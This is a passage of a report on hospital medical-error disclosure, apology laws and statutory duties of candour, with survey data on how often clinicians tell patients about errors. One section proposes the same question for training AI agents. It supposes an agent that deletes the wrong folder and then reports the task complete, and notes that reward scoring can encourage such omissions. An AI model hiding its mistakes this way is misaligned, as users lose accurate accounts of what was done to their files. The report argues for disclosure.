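# Medical Error Disclosure Programs and Apology Laws, and What They Suggest for Training AI Agents to Report Their Mistakes

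## Medical errors, malpractice claims and the choice to tell or stay silent

A medical error disclosure program is a hospital's procedure for telling patients or their families that something went wrong in their care. An apology law is a state rule of evidence that keeps some statements of regret out of a later trial. Both spread in the United States from the late twentieth century onward, in response to an older practice of telling injured patients little and contesting their demands for compensation. Companies that build AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, face a related choice about whether to train those agents to report their own mistakes.

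In *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, Shannon, Espin and colleagues (2025) simulated a typical medical error and asked 30 teams of physicians and nurses to disclose it to an actress. In the scenario, a woman with diabetes is in hospital for a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Her physician handwrites an insulin order as "7U" instead of the approved "7 units". A nurse reads the U as a zero, checks with a second nurse, and gives 70 units, ten times the intended dose. The nurse soon finds the patient unresponsive. Staff treat her for low blood sugar, and she recovers after a night in intensive care.

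The patient knows only that she suddenly fell ill and woke up in intensive care. Her symptoms cannot show whether there was an error, because low blood sugar is a known risk of insulin even at the right dose. The evidence is in the order sheet and the nurses' memories. She could ask for her records, but she would need a reason to suspect an error and enough medical knowledge to see that one badly written letter had led to the wrong dose. Unless someone tells her, she will probably go home believing that her diabetes caused the episode.

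### Error, harm and negligence

The usual definition of a medical error comes from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on patient safety. It defines an error as the failure to complete a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. In the insulin case, the plan was sound but the nurse did not carry it out as intended. If the physician had misjudged the patient's needs and deliberately ordered 70 units, the error would have been in the plan. Both count as errors whether or not they harm the patient.

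An adverse event is harm that comes from medical care rather than from the illness, whether or not an error caused it. In this case, it is the episode of low blood sugar. If the second nurse had questioned the order in time, the case would have been a near miss, an error that does no harm only because of luck or early detection. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a federal patient-safety website, gives the example of a nurse who hands one patient's pills to another in the same room, who notices the mistake and alerts the nurse.

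Adverse events also happen without any error. PSNet cites a case from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of hospital records, in which a patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The procedure probably caused the stroke, although the patient needed the test and was not at high risk of a stroke, and staff performed it in the standard way.

In malpractice law, the standard of care is the level of care that the profession expects of its members in the circumstances, and negligence is care that falls below it. In another case from the Harvard study, a physician made only a limited examination of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing, and kept reassuring him as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later the patient had lost 14 kilograms and had colon cancer that had spread. The reviewers judged that a proper investigation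 might have found the cancer while it was still curable, and called the care negligent.

An error is not always negligent, since competent people also misread handwriting. Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) studied the injuries of 1,133 hospital patients disabled by their treatment. They attributed 58 percent of the adverse events to errors in care and nearly half of those to negligence, so a little over half involved an error but no negligence. The insulin overdose could be judged either way, because the physician departed from the approved way of writing the dose but the nurse did seek a second opinion. Experts often disagree about such cases. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers who read the same charts usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred, and harm that once looked unavoidable can come to look preventable as safety advances.

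### From injury to claim

A claim is any request by a patient for compensation, and it becomes a lawsuit when the patient files it in court. Liability costs are the compensation that patients receive plus the legal costs of handling claims. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, counting only written demands as claims. Compensation came to about $376 million, and defending the claims cost another $73 million. On average, claims closed five years after the injury.

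Most negligent injuries never lead to a malpractice claim. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with statewide data on malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, 8 filed a claim, or about 1.5 percent after weighting. Statewide, they estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims. That ratio of 7.6 to 1 overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the researchers did not class as negligent injuries.

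Malpractice claims that involve no error are common too. The physicians who worked with Studdert and colleagues found no error in 37 percent of the claims. Insurers or courts awarded money in 28 percent of the claims where an injury had involved no error, compared with 73 percent of those where an error had caused the injury. In about one claim in six, an error had harmed the patient but the patient received no money.

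Patients' ignorance of what happened could help explain both mismatches. A patient who blames an overdose on her diabetes has no reason to file a claim, while one who cannot get an explanation may file to get one. Studdert and colleagues leaned toward this account of the claims without error. They argued that the pattern showed how hard it is for patients and their attorneys to learn what happened before a claim begins, and that it did not fit the idea of opportunistic lawyers chasing doubtful cases. The New York figures are weaker evidence for this explanation. They show that few injured patients filed claims, but even a patient who knew everything might have decided that the injury was too slight or a lawsuit too much trouble.

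### Deny and defend

Hospitals have traditionally responded to harm by saying little, admitting nothing and contesting claims, an approach called "deny and defend". In *Nurturing a Culture of Patient Safety and Achieving Lower Malpractice Risk*, Boothman, Imhoff and Campbell described how it worked at the University of Michigan Health System before 2001. The self-insured health system regularly sent new lawsuits to outside trial lawyers. From 1994 Michigan required patients to give notice before suing, but the health system rarely used the notice period to investigate. Its two review committees typically looked at a case just before trial. Most cases were settled regardless of their merits, after long and expensive litigation.

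Lawyers' advice was central to this system. They told caregivers not to discuss a claim with anyone, for fear that an unguarded admission would be used as evidence, and clinicians seemed relieved to hear it. Boothman and colleagues argue that this silence helped produce the lawsuits everyone feared. Patients who got no answers drew their own conclusions and hired lawyers, who sued before either side knew whether there was a real dispute. Each new suit strengthened the hospital's belief that an injury would lead to a legal fight. Boothman and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which plaintiffs dropped 58.6 percent of malpractice cases, mainly because information that emerged during the investigation showed the case was weak. This is a reformers' account, since Boothman and Campbell helped lead the program that replaced deny and defend at Michigan, but the dropped cases are consistent with what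 Studdert and colleagues found about claims without error.

Clinicians say they stay silent about errors because they fear being sued, but they also give other reasons. Sattar, Johnson and Lawton (2020), in *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, combined 15 interview and focus-group studies from seven countries, with 829 health professionals among the participants. Some wanted to be open with patients but believed that a lawsuit would follow. Others feared losing their jobs or being ostracized at work. One nurse described a colleague who told a family about an adverse event, believing it was the right thing to do, and was lectured and told not to do it again.

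Shame and shock can keep people silent before they have thought about lawyers. In *Promoting a culture of sharing the error*, residents (doctors in specialist training) described panic right after a mistake, then shame and guilt, and at that stage they could not talk to others about it. How much shame matters seems to vary. In *Breaking the Silence*, a survey of nurses in Saudi Arabia, fear of losing the patient's trust had the highest average rating among the psychological barriers and fear of shame the lowest.

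Many clinicians have also never learned how to tell a patient about an error. Some clinicians in the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed had taken courses on breaking bad news, such as a cancer diagnosis, but none on explaining harm the hospital had caused. The doctors in *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* had learned the law on errors and how to file an internal report, but they still felt unprepared when they or a colleague made a mistake. They also found the subject close to taboo in some departments.

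In several of the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed, clinicians also saw a patient's not having noticed an error as a reason to say nothing, and some regarded this silence as kind. One said of errors that never reach the patient, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it."

Fear of lawsuits does not fully explain why doctors stay silent about errors. *Promoting quality improvement*, an article on the disclosure of clinical audits, cites historical work by Kelly and Quick, who found that doctors were reluctant to tell patients about harm long before modern liability systems existed. The profession valued candor among doctors because they learn from one another's mistakes, but it never agreed that it owed patients the same candor. If that history is right, protecting clinicians from lawsuits would remove only one of several reasons for staying silent.

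Hospitals are also silent about harm that they have failed to recognize. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025 by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that the inspector general's reviewers had already identified among hospitalized Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed about half of the 299 events, which occurred among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. In many cases staff did not think of the event as harm, often because the hospital used a narrow definition. Even staff who are willing to be honest with patients cannot disclose harm they have not recognized.

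### The move toward disclosure

The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, made an early and influential break with deny and defend. After it lost two major malpractice cases in the mid-1980s, its leaders set up an informal team to examine incidents that might lead to litigation. *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards* (2002) recounts how the team learned that a medication error had killed a patient whose family would probably never have found out. The team told the family exactly what had happened and offered to help them seek a settlement. The Hospitalist's *Empathic Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* dates that decision to 1987. It grew into a hospital-wide policy, but the wider profession took notice only when Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk management*, reported the results. California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES* noted at the time that an editorial in the same journal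 urged private hospitals to adopt similar policies.

*To Err Is Human*, first released in November 1999, a few weeks before that editorial, helped make medical error a national concern with its estimate of up to nearly 100,000 deaths a year. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including unanticipated ones. Openness had long been an ethical duty in theory, but Benjamin, Peterson and colleagues argue in *The power and pain of words* (2025) that policies and structures did not support it until that requirement.

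Michigan changed its approach in the fall of 2001, when its claims managers began circulating principles that committed the health system to paying quickly when unreasonable care had caused an injury and to defending its staff when the care had been reasonable. The result was an early communication-and-resolution program (CRP). Under a CRP, the hospital finds harm, tells the patient, investigates, and offers an apology and compensation where care was at fault.

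Meanwhile, state legislatures were passing apology laws. As of a 2008 survey, most states kept at least expressions of sympathy out of evidence, according to PSNet's *Disclosure of Errors* (2019). Also in 2008, the veterans' health system drew on Lexington's principles for a national disclosure policy. In 2016, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published its CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution) toolkit to help hospitals set up their own programs. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, report that the federal agency in charge of Medicare has begun requiring hospitals to state whether they have an evidence-based CRP.

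### The same choice for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and then reports to a user. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, rebuilds most of it from an older copy, and reports that the task is complete. The agent can draw on a record of its actions, including the deletion, when it writes the report. The user sees only the report and, like the patient with diabetes, has no reason to look further. An agent that has made a mistake often has more information about it than the user does, and training largely determines whether the agent passes that information on. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model's behavior receives a score called the reward, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If the scoring process misses the deletion and rewards the claim of success, it encourages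 reports that leave mistakes out. A higher reward for admitting the deletion would encourage the agent to disclose mistakes. This report first examines the experience of hospitals on its own terms, and then what it supports about training agents to tell users plainly about mistakes that affect them.

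## Disclosure: what patients must be told, and how often they are

Disclosure means telling the affected patient or family that something went wrong, and it can be full, partial or absent. A full disclosure states the error, its cause and effects, who is responsible, and what staff will do to repair the harm and prevent another error. PSNet's definition also includes an apology. A partial disclosure leaves out some of these components.

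Suppose staff visit the woman with diabetes after her night in intensive care. In a full disclosure, they would tell her that a nurse misread a handwritten order and gave her ten times the intended dose of insulin, and that the overdose made her unconscious. They would accept responsibility on the hospital's behalf, explain what care she needs now, and describe how the hospital will change the way it handles insulin orders. In a partial disclosure, they might say only that her blood sugar fell dangerously low and that she needed intensive care. That account would be true, but she could go home believing that her diabetes was to blame.

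Doctors may think they are disclosing an error while leaving out much of it. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, researchers in Malaysia gave 276 doctors descriptions of several errors, including an insulin overdose. About half of the doctors believed they were disclosing the errors, but only 10.1 percent met the study's definition of disclosure.

### Incident reports and informed consent

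Disclosure differs from incident reporting, in which staff tell their own hospital or a regulator about an event so that someone can investigate it. A nurse who files a report about an overdose has informed the hospital but not the patient. Incident reports do help hospitals find events they need to disclose. Harrison, Adams and colleagues (2025) interviewed health service staff for *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia*. One interviewee described screening as many as 1,800 incidents a month for harm serious enough to trigger a legal duty to disclose.

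Informed consent comes before treatment, when a clinician explains the risks and the patient agrees to go ahead. Disclosure comes afterwards and concerns what happened. A patient who accepts a small risk of bleeding has not been told that bleeding occurred, or that a surgeon's slip caused it. Under *Regulations for service providers and managers*, guidance from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, an incident can trigger the legal duty to disclose even if the patient consented to the procedure.

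### Hard cases

A near miss does no harm, so there are no effects to explain, and CQC excludes near misses from the incidents that trigger England's formal disclosure procedure. Telling the patient still makes sense if they noticed the error, as in PSNet's example of a patient who received a roommate's pills, or if they could help prevent a repeat. Otherwise, an internal report may prevent a repeat just as well, and telling the patient may only cause worry.

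An error can also reach the patient without doing harm, as when a nurse gives a double dose of a mild painkiller. England's formal procedure does not cover such errors, but health services there have a general duty to be open with patients whatever the level of harm. Clinicians can conclude too early that an error was harmless, so CQC's definition of harm includes harm that may only appear later.

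A clinician who discovers an error made at another hospital may be unsure who should tell the patient. CQC says the hospital that finds the error should inform the one where it happened and be open with the patient about what it has found. The hospital where the error happened then carries out the formal procedure. This works only if clinicians are willing to expose one another's errors. Two patient advocates who worked with Gleason, Yuan and colleagues (2024) on *Patient-informed exploration of the aftermath of a diagnostic problem or mistake* described a sense that clinicians avoid this because they fear repercussions for themselves.

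Staff sometimes know that a patient was harmed but not why. Before anyone compared the insulin dose with the order sheet, staff could not have known whether an error had caused the patient's low blood sugar. They could still have told her family what had happened and that they were investigating, without guessing that her diabetes was to blame. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a legal analysis, defines candor as full frankness about both the harm and its explanation, and recognizes that finding the explanation may take time. Full disclosure may therefore take more than one conversation.

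Some errors are discovered only years later, when a hospital reviews old cases or recalls patients for checks. CQC applies the duty to these errors too. If the error happened before the law existed, the hospital is not legally required to follow the formal procedure, but CQC still expects it to apologize and tell the patient what it found.

### Where physicians and risk managers disagree

Risk managers are the hospital staff who try to limit legal and financial losses, and physicians often work with them when deciding what to tell a patient. Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington, compared the views of the two groups. Relias Media's *Disclosure gap is apparent with docs* reports these results:

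| | Physicians | Risk managers |
|---|---|---|
| Support disclosing serious errors | 98% | 98% |
| Support disclosing minor errors | 77% | 74% |
| Support disclosing near misses | 30% | 19% |
| Less likely to disclose a serious error if the patient seems not to want to know | 30.3% | 19% |
| Less likely if the patient is unaware of the error | 23.2% | 8.5% |
| Less likely if the physician might get sued | 23.7% | 2.5% |
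| Less likely if the patient might not understand | 60.6% | 47.2% |

The two groups held almost the same views on serious and minor errors, but physicians were more willing to tell patients about near misses. Relias Media concluded that some efforts to promote full disclosure had worked better with physicians than with risk managers. But when the error was serious, more physicians than risk managers accepted each of these reasons for holding back, and the largest difference concerned lawsuits. Fear of legal trouble therefore seems to have influenced physicians more than risk managers.

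Both groups also considered a tenfold insulin overdose that resulted from a badly written order, much like the case in the simulation. According to Relias Media's *Survey*, both favored disclosure, but 31.8 percent of physicians said they would "probably" disclose the error, compared with 11.1 percent of risk managers.

### What patients report

In national surveys, about a third of Americans who believe that a medical error occurred say that someone at the facility told them about it or acknowledged it. The IHI/NPSF Lucian Leape Institute and NORC (2017) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,536 adults for *Americans’ Experiences with Medical Errors and Views on Patient Safety*. Forty-one percent had experienced what they considered a medical error, in their own care or that of someone close to them. In 32 percent of those cases, respondents said that a health care provider or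 someone else at the facility had told them about the error. The most common errors were missed, wrong or delayed diagnoses.

Patients often did not get an open account of an error even when the facility knew about it. Among respondents who said someone had reported the error, 52 percent said a provider or staff member spoke openly and directly about it. Forty-two percent said someone apologized and took responsibility, 24 percent said the facility denied responsibility, and 9 percent said it altered medical records.

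Gleason and colleagues found a similar rate in a 2023 survey about diagnosis. Of 3,684 people in a national panel, 1,216 described a diagnostic problem or mistake in the previous four years that had affected them or someone close to them. When asked, 35.9 percent said someone at the place where it happened had acknowledged that something had gone wrong. Other parts of full disclosure were rarer. Fewer than one in five heard what the provider was doing to prevent similar problems, and about one in ten received information about a formal review of the cause.

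The two surveys do not show whether disclosure became more common between 2017 and 2023. Gleason and colleagues studied only diagnosis, and their question about acknowledgement also covered patients who had discovered the mistake themselves and then complained. Their survey's response rate was only 26.5 percent.

Harmed patients who answered a survey by the news organization ProPublica gave a much bleaker account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians rarely apologize after patient adverse events, survey finds* reports that only 9 percent of the 236 respondents said the medical organization had disclosed the harm voluntarily, and another 9 percent said it had done so only when forced to. The respondents chose to take part, and nearly 20 percent of the events had led to a malpractice claim, a far higher share than Localio and colleagues found in New York. People in a dispute with a hospital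 were probably heavily overrepresented, so the 9 percent figure for voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to the overall rate.

### What clinicians say they would do, and what they have done

*Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process*, an Irish study, uses the term "disclosure gap" for the difference between the moral duty to disclose and what happens in practice. *Most physicians still don't disclose errors* (2007) describes an example from a survey of 538 faculty physicians, residents and medical students at American academic medical centers. Among the faculty and residents, 97 percent said they would disclose a hypothetical error that caused minor harm, and 93 percent said they would disclose one that caused major harm. But only 41 percent had ever disclosed a real minor error (one that led to discomfort or longer treatment), and 5 percent had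 disclosed a major one (one that led to disability or death). Nineteen percent admitted to making a minor error and not disclosing it, and 4 percent admitted to doing so with a major error.

These are percentages of physicians, so they do not show how many errors patients were told about. A physician who disclosed one minor error and concealed ten would still be among the 41 percent. A physician who had never disabled or killed a patient by mistake had no major error to disclose, which may explain much of the drop from 93 to 5 percent. Having no error to disclose is a less convincing explanation for minor errors. Lauris Kaldjian, the study's lead author, noted that the answers, taken at face value, would mean that over half of the physicians had never made an error, and considered that highly unlikely. Some had presumably forgotten their errors, failed to recognize them or preferred not to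 admit them.

*The right to be informed and fear of disclosure* reports a similar contrast at an Italian cancer center, where all the medical directors interviewed recognized the importance of disclosure but half had never disclosed an error to a patient. Here too, some of that half may not have had an error to disclose.

Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) report a larger survey in *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, with a response rate of 62.9 percent. Ninety-eight percent of respondents supported disclosing serious errors, and 58 percent had disclosed one. Only 5 percent had done so in Kaldjian's survey, perhaps because that survey counted only errors that led to disability or death and included doctors still in training. Physicians in the two countries gave similar answers despite their different malpractice systems,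 and those who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure.

*Choosing your words carefully* (2006) used the same survey to examine what physicians meant by disclosure. Each physician read one of four descriptions of a serious error and chose among scripted statements to the patient. Nearly all of them supported disclosure in general, but even without a real patient to face, only 42 percent chose a statement that explicitly mentioned an error. Another 56 percent mentioned the adverse event but not the error. Nineteen percent would volunteer nothing about the cause, and 63 percent would give no specific information about preventing future errors.

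They were also less open about errors that the patient was unlikely to notice. When the error was fairly apparent, 51 percent explicitly mentioned it, compared with 32 percent when it was less apparent. Infection Control Today quoted the researchers as saying that basing disclosure on the patient's awareness was "not ethically defensible". Specialty made an even larger difference: 58 percent of medical specialists mentioned the error, compared with only 19 percent of surgeons.

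A study of primary care physicians ten years later also found that most would give only a partial account. Researchers sent two hypothetical cases to 630 physicians in three American health systems, and 333 responded (Medical Xpress, *Many primary care doctors are reluctant to talk about medical errors*, 2016). In one case, several doctors shared responsibility for a delayed diagnosis of breast cancer. In the other, poor coordination among doctors delayed the response to a cancer patient's symptoms. For each case, the physicians chose whether to give a full response, a partial one or none on four matters: an apology, an explanation, the cause, and plans to prevent a recurrence.

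Most of the physicians would not have fully disclosed either error. 77 percent would have told the patient with breast cancer nothing about the cause or referred vaguely to miscommunication, and 58 percent would have done the same in the other case. Physicians who felt personally responsible or considered the event serious were more likely to disclose. Shared responsibility may therefore make disclosure less likely, because each doctor can regard the error as someone else's. These were written answers, and being open in them had no consequences, so actual conversations could well be less open.

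### Why the rates differ

The 58 percent and 32 percent figures can both be right because the surveys measure different things. Gallagher and colleagues counted physicians who had ever disclosed a serious error, while the 2017 survey counted errors that patients knew about. The figures also depend on what counts as disclosure. A doctor who tells a patient about a complication without mentioning the error may consider that disclosure, but the patient may not.

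Patient surveys also miss people who never learned that an error occurred. If nobody tells the woman with diabetes about the overdose, she will say in a survey that she has never experienced a medical error, so she won't be counted among the patients who weren't told. This makes disclosure look more common than it is.

The size of the effect depends on how often patients discover errors on their own. Let *d* be the share of all errors that hospitals disclose, and *s* the share of undisclosed errors that patients discover for themselves. Patients then know about a share *d* + (1 − *d*)*s* of all errors, and the disclosure rate in a survey is:

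*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*)

If patients discovered every undisclosed error, *s* would be 1 and the survey would give the true disclosure rate. If they discovered only a quarter of them, a survey rate of 32 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 11 percent. The quarter is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real value of *s*. But physicians in *Choosing your words carefully* were least open about errors that patients would be least likely to notice, so surveys probably miss many of the cases where disclosure is rarest.

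Another bias lowers the figures. In the 2017 survey, 39 percent of people with experience of an error said it involved disrespectful treatment, and 42 percent said a diagnosis did not make sense. Clinicians would not regard all of these as errors, so in some cases they may have had nothing to disclose. To avoid both problems, researchers would need to identify errors independently, for example from medical records, and then find out whether each patient heard about them.

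### Legal duties to disclose

The United States relies mainly on accreditation rules and professional standards, although PSNet notes that some states require disclosure by law. Elsewhere, governments have legislated because voluntary policies were unreliable. Harrison and colleagues describe how British patient groups campaigned for years for a statutory duty of candour, which requires health services to tell patients about specified harm. It took effect in 2014 for NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals. Australia had a national framework for open disclosure, but many hospitals followed it inconsistently, and the state of Victoria introduced its own statutory duty in 2022.

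In England, the formal procedure applies to an unintended or unexpected incident during CQC-regulated care that, in a healthcare professional's reasonable opinion, led or might lead to death or to severe or moderate harm. For NHS trusts, moderate harm means significant but not permanent harm that requires a moderate increase in treatment, such as a transfer to intensive care. The insulin overdose would probably qualify. The stroke during angiography in the Harvard study might not, because the duty requires something unexpected in the care itself, and staff had performed the test in the standard way. Whether the duty applies does not depend on fault.

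Other English providers, such as care homes, use different criteria for harm, including pain or impairment that lasts at least 28 days, so the same incident can trigger the duty in one kind of service but not in another. *Duty of candour and patient safety incidents* (Viggers, 2024) describes further confusion after NHS England expanded the definition of moderate harm in its incident-reporting system. CQC and NHS England responded that their different wordings had the same meaning, and CQC sought to amend the regulations. *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*, which reports on a government consultation, lists inconsistent understanding and application of the duty, and a lack of training, among the themes in the responses.

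Ireland uses a list of incidents instead of a general test of harm. According to Irish Legal News' *Mandatory open disclosure law now in force*, health services must disclose the listed incidents, most of which involve death or serious injury, to the patient or family and also notify an outside body. The law took effect on September 26, 2024, except for one section (Irish Statute Book, *Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023 (Commencement) Order 2024*). A list leaves less room for argument about how serious an injury is, but it can omit some kinds of serious harm.

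Victoria's duty applies when a patient suffers moderate or severe harm in a "serious adverse patient safety event". The health service must give the patient, family or carer a written account of the facts, an apology, and a description of its response and the steps it is taking to prevent a recurrence. Staff described a requirement to contact the family within 24 hours, and patients who do not want to take part must opt out in writing.

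### Compliance and families' experience in Victoria

Harrison and colleagues surveyed 170 staff about two years after the law took effect and interviewed 25 of them. Seventy-eight percent of those who answered the question believed their organization followed the law's requirements, but only 66 percent said staff complied with the duty correctly in practice. Managers gave more favorable answers than other staff. Respondents had volunteered for the study, and nearly half held management roles, so actual compliance may be lower. The survey also recorded only opinions, since the researchers did not check a set of incidents to see which patients had been told.

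The interviews showed why compliance is hard to judge. Some services used the severity of the harm to decide whether the duty applied. Others looked for fault, which tended to exclude complications of properly performed treatment. The same injury could therefore lead to a written explanation at one hospital and none at another. One interviewee said that opinion on an event could be "50/50 in a room full of people". A survey respondent said that staff could deliberately avoid the formal procedure by not classifying an event as serious.

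*Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour* (Adams, Bowditch and colleagues, 2026) studied the same law from the patients' side. It drew on survey answers from 72 patients and family members and interviews with 13 people, 5 of whom had also answered the survey. Thirty-four survey respondents had experienced an adverse event. Half of them said staff were not open about it, about a third said staff were, and the rest were unsure. Twenty-one of the 34 (62 percent) had identified the incident themselves. Only 8 of the 31 people who answered a question about the disclosure meeting said they were satisfied with it.

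These figures do not show that hospitals broke the law in half of the cases, because 16 of the 34 respondents reported no harm or only minor harm, and many of their events may have been below the legal threshold. The sample was also small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. But several interviewees said that the formal process began only after they complained, although the law makes the health service responsible for starting it. Before the study, 61 percent of survey respondents had never heard of the duty, which makes it harder for patients to notice when a hospital ignores it.

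Families who went through the process had mixed experiences. One person was grateful for the chance to understand the event and let go of shame and guilt. Others found it exhausting to relive what had happened, or felt intimidated by a table of senior doctors. Several objected to the threshold because the hospital decided what counted as serious, and they thought hospitals often overlooked psychological harm.

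### The box-ticking objection

Critics of legal mandates worry that hospitals will follow the required steps without becoming more honest. Benjamin and Gallagher warn of "check-the-box" programs and note that most countries have avoided legal mandates for responding to harm. The Victorian studies offer some support for this concern. A participant in the study by Adams and colleagues felt the hospital had "ticked the box of the review" and then offered no follow-up for a lasting injury. Some people doubted that an apology required by law could be sincere.

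Staff had similar complaints about the procedure. In the survey by Harrison and colleagues, 38 of the 110 people who wrote about difficulties mentioned rigid deadlines, which could force staff to approach a family in the first days of grief. One interviewee estimated that 90 percent of families declined to take part. Families who wanted no further contact still had to sign a form saying so, and staff found its wording legalistic.

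Supporters of a legal duty can reply that voluntary policies relied too much on each hospital's goodwill. Staff in Victoria said the law had brought serious events to senior leaders' attention and that deadlines made organizations act. Fifty-three percent of those who answered the question thought accountability to patients and families had increased. A formal letter may also be worth having for a patient who would otherwise hear nothing, even if it falls short of what they wanted.

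The disagreement is partly about whether mandates lead hospitals to tell more patients or mainly add paperwork to conversations that would have happened anyway. Neither Victorian study can settle this, because neither compared disclosure rates before and after the law. Many complaints were about how hospitals carried out the duty, and critics often wanted to keep the duty but change the procedure. Staff asked for flexible deadlines and simpler paperwork, while patients and families wanted plainer language, continued contact after the review, and a less demanding process for harm that the law does not class as serious.

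## Apology, explanation and patients' trust

"I'm sorry" can express sympathy or admit responsibility. Benjamin and colleagues contrast telling people you are sorry that their dog died with apologizing for hitting the dog with your car. Someone who apologizes may also explain what happened and promise to repair the harm. In the insulin case, the physician could say any of the following:

| Part of the apology | Sample sentence |
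|---|---|
| Sympathy | "I'm so sorry you had such a frightening night." |
| Admission of responsibility | "We gave you far too much insulin, and that was our mistake." |
| Explanation | "I wrote '7U' on the order, and the nurse read the U as a zero." |
| Promise of repair | "You won't pay for the extra night, and we are changing how we write insulin orders." |

According to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a full apology combines regret, an admission of fault, and action such as compensation. A partial apology expresses regret or sympathy without admitting fault. Such sympathy would suit any patient who had spent a night in intensive care, whatever the reason. Some scholars also count an explanation as part of an apology, but an explanation without an admission of fault can sound like an excuse.

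England's statutory duty requires only a partial apology, an "expression of sorrow or regret" that need not admit fault. That is enough when a patient suffers a complication that clinicians warned about and did nothing wrong to cause. The clinicians should explain the complication candidly, but they have no fault to admit. Whether an apology admits fault also matters in court, since some US state apology laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

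### What patients want to hear

For *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors* (2004), Mazor and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,500 members of an American health plan, and about two-thirds replied. Shannon and colleagues report what they wanted after an error:

- 98.8 percent wanted someone to tell them as soon as staff discovered it.
- 98.7 percent wanted to know what the staff would do to prevent similar errors.
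- 97.1 percent wanted a full explanation.
- 90.0 percent wanted to hear about it in person.
- 87.6 percent wanted an apology.

Slightly more people wanted information than wanted an apology. But respondents did not have to choose between the items, and nearly all of them agreed to nearly everything, so the survey cannot show what matters most to a patient who receives only some of these things.

In the interview studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed, patients asked for information, sincere regret and a promise of improvement. One wanted every detail, "whether I understood it or not", to sort through the facts and reach a conclusion. Another, whose father had died, wanted to know that the death had led to changes.

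Patients also want staff to listen. Michelle Mello was the senior author of a study based on interviews with 27 patients, 3 family members and 10 staff at three American hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs. In an article from Stanford Law School, she explained that doctors tend to concentrate on medical information, while many families need them to stop talking and hear how the event affected the family. One woman interviewed for *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process*, the Irish study, had spent days deciding what to say when staff asked how she had been, but nobody asked. Another patient resented hearing over and over that she would be "fine", because her life now was not fine to her.

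### How clinicians apologize

Shannon and colleagues recorded 49 simulated disclosures in the United States and Canada. Thirty teams disclosed the insulin overdose, and 19 surgical teams told an actress that they had lost a suspicious growth after removing it from her cervix, which would make diagnosis harder. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

The American teams covered up to nine topics, in a fairly consistent order: opening remarks, the facts, responsibility, the clinicians' feelings, the patient's feelings, safety policy, prevention, compensation and closing remarks. All 38 teams discussed the facts and prevention, 37 discussed responsibility, and only 8 discussed compensation. The prevention figure is weak evidence of what clinicians volunteer, because the actresses had instructions to ask about prevention if nobody brought it up.

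The 49 teams made 154 apologies, or about three per conversation. Two teams never apologized, while two others did so nine times. Physicians made 90 of the apologies and nurses 64. Women were a third of the physicians but made nearly half of the physicians' apologies.

In 94 percent of the conversations, a clinician apologized at least once while discussing the patient's feelings. One nurse said it "must have been really scary to wake up in the ICU" and apologized for her part in it. In 41 percent, a clinician apologized while discussing the clinicians' own feelings. One surgeon spoke of feeling horrible and having a sleepless night.

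Shannon and colleagues argue that an apology like the surgeon's can suggest regret for the clinician's own distress rather than for the patient's harm. They also think patients might miss an apology surrounded by details about policy or compensation. These are the researchers' interpretations, because their analysis did not include ratings by patients.

Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025), in *Error disclosure*, asked 102 resident doctors to record replies to videos of a patient whose care team had missed a worrying mammogram result for a year. In the first video, she asks whether the lump she has found was visible on the earlier mammogram. In the second, she is tearful and anxious after learning of the delay, and in the third she says she no longer trusts the medical system. Panels of laypeople recruited online rated each reply on a five-point scale for qualities such as honesty,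 accountability and empathy.

The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when a reply included each element, controlling for the other elements. Parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| What the resident did | Patient asks about the mammogram | Patient is tearful about the delay | Patient has lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted responsibility or disclosed the error | 0.48 | 0.18 | (0.09) |
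| Expressed personal feelings or remorse | 0.43 | 0.47 | (−0.04) |
| Apologized | 0.34 | (0.11) | (0.03) |
| Discussed investigation or prevention | 0.34 | (0.14) | (0.13) |
| Showed empathy | (0.05) | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Sided with the patient or offered to rebuild the partnership | (−0.29) | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Described the next steps in her care | (0.12) | 0.18 | 0.17 |

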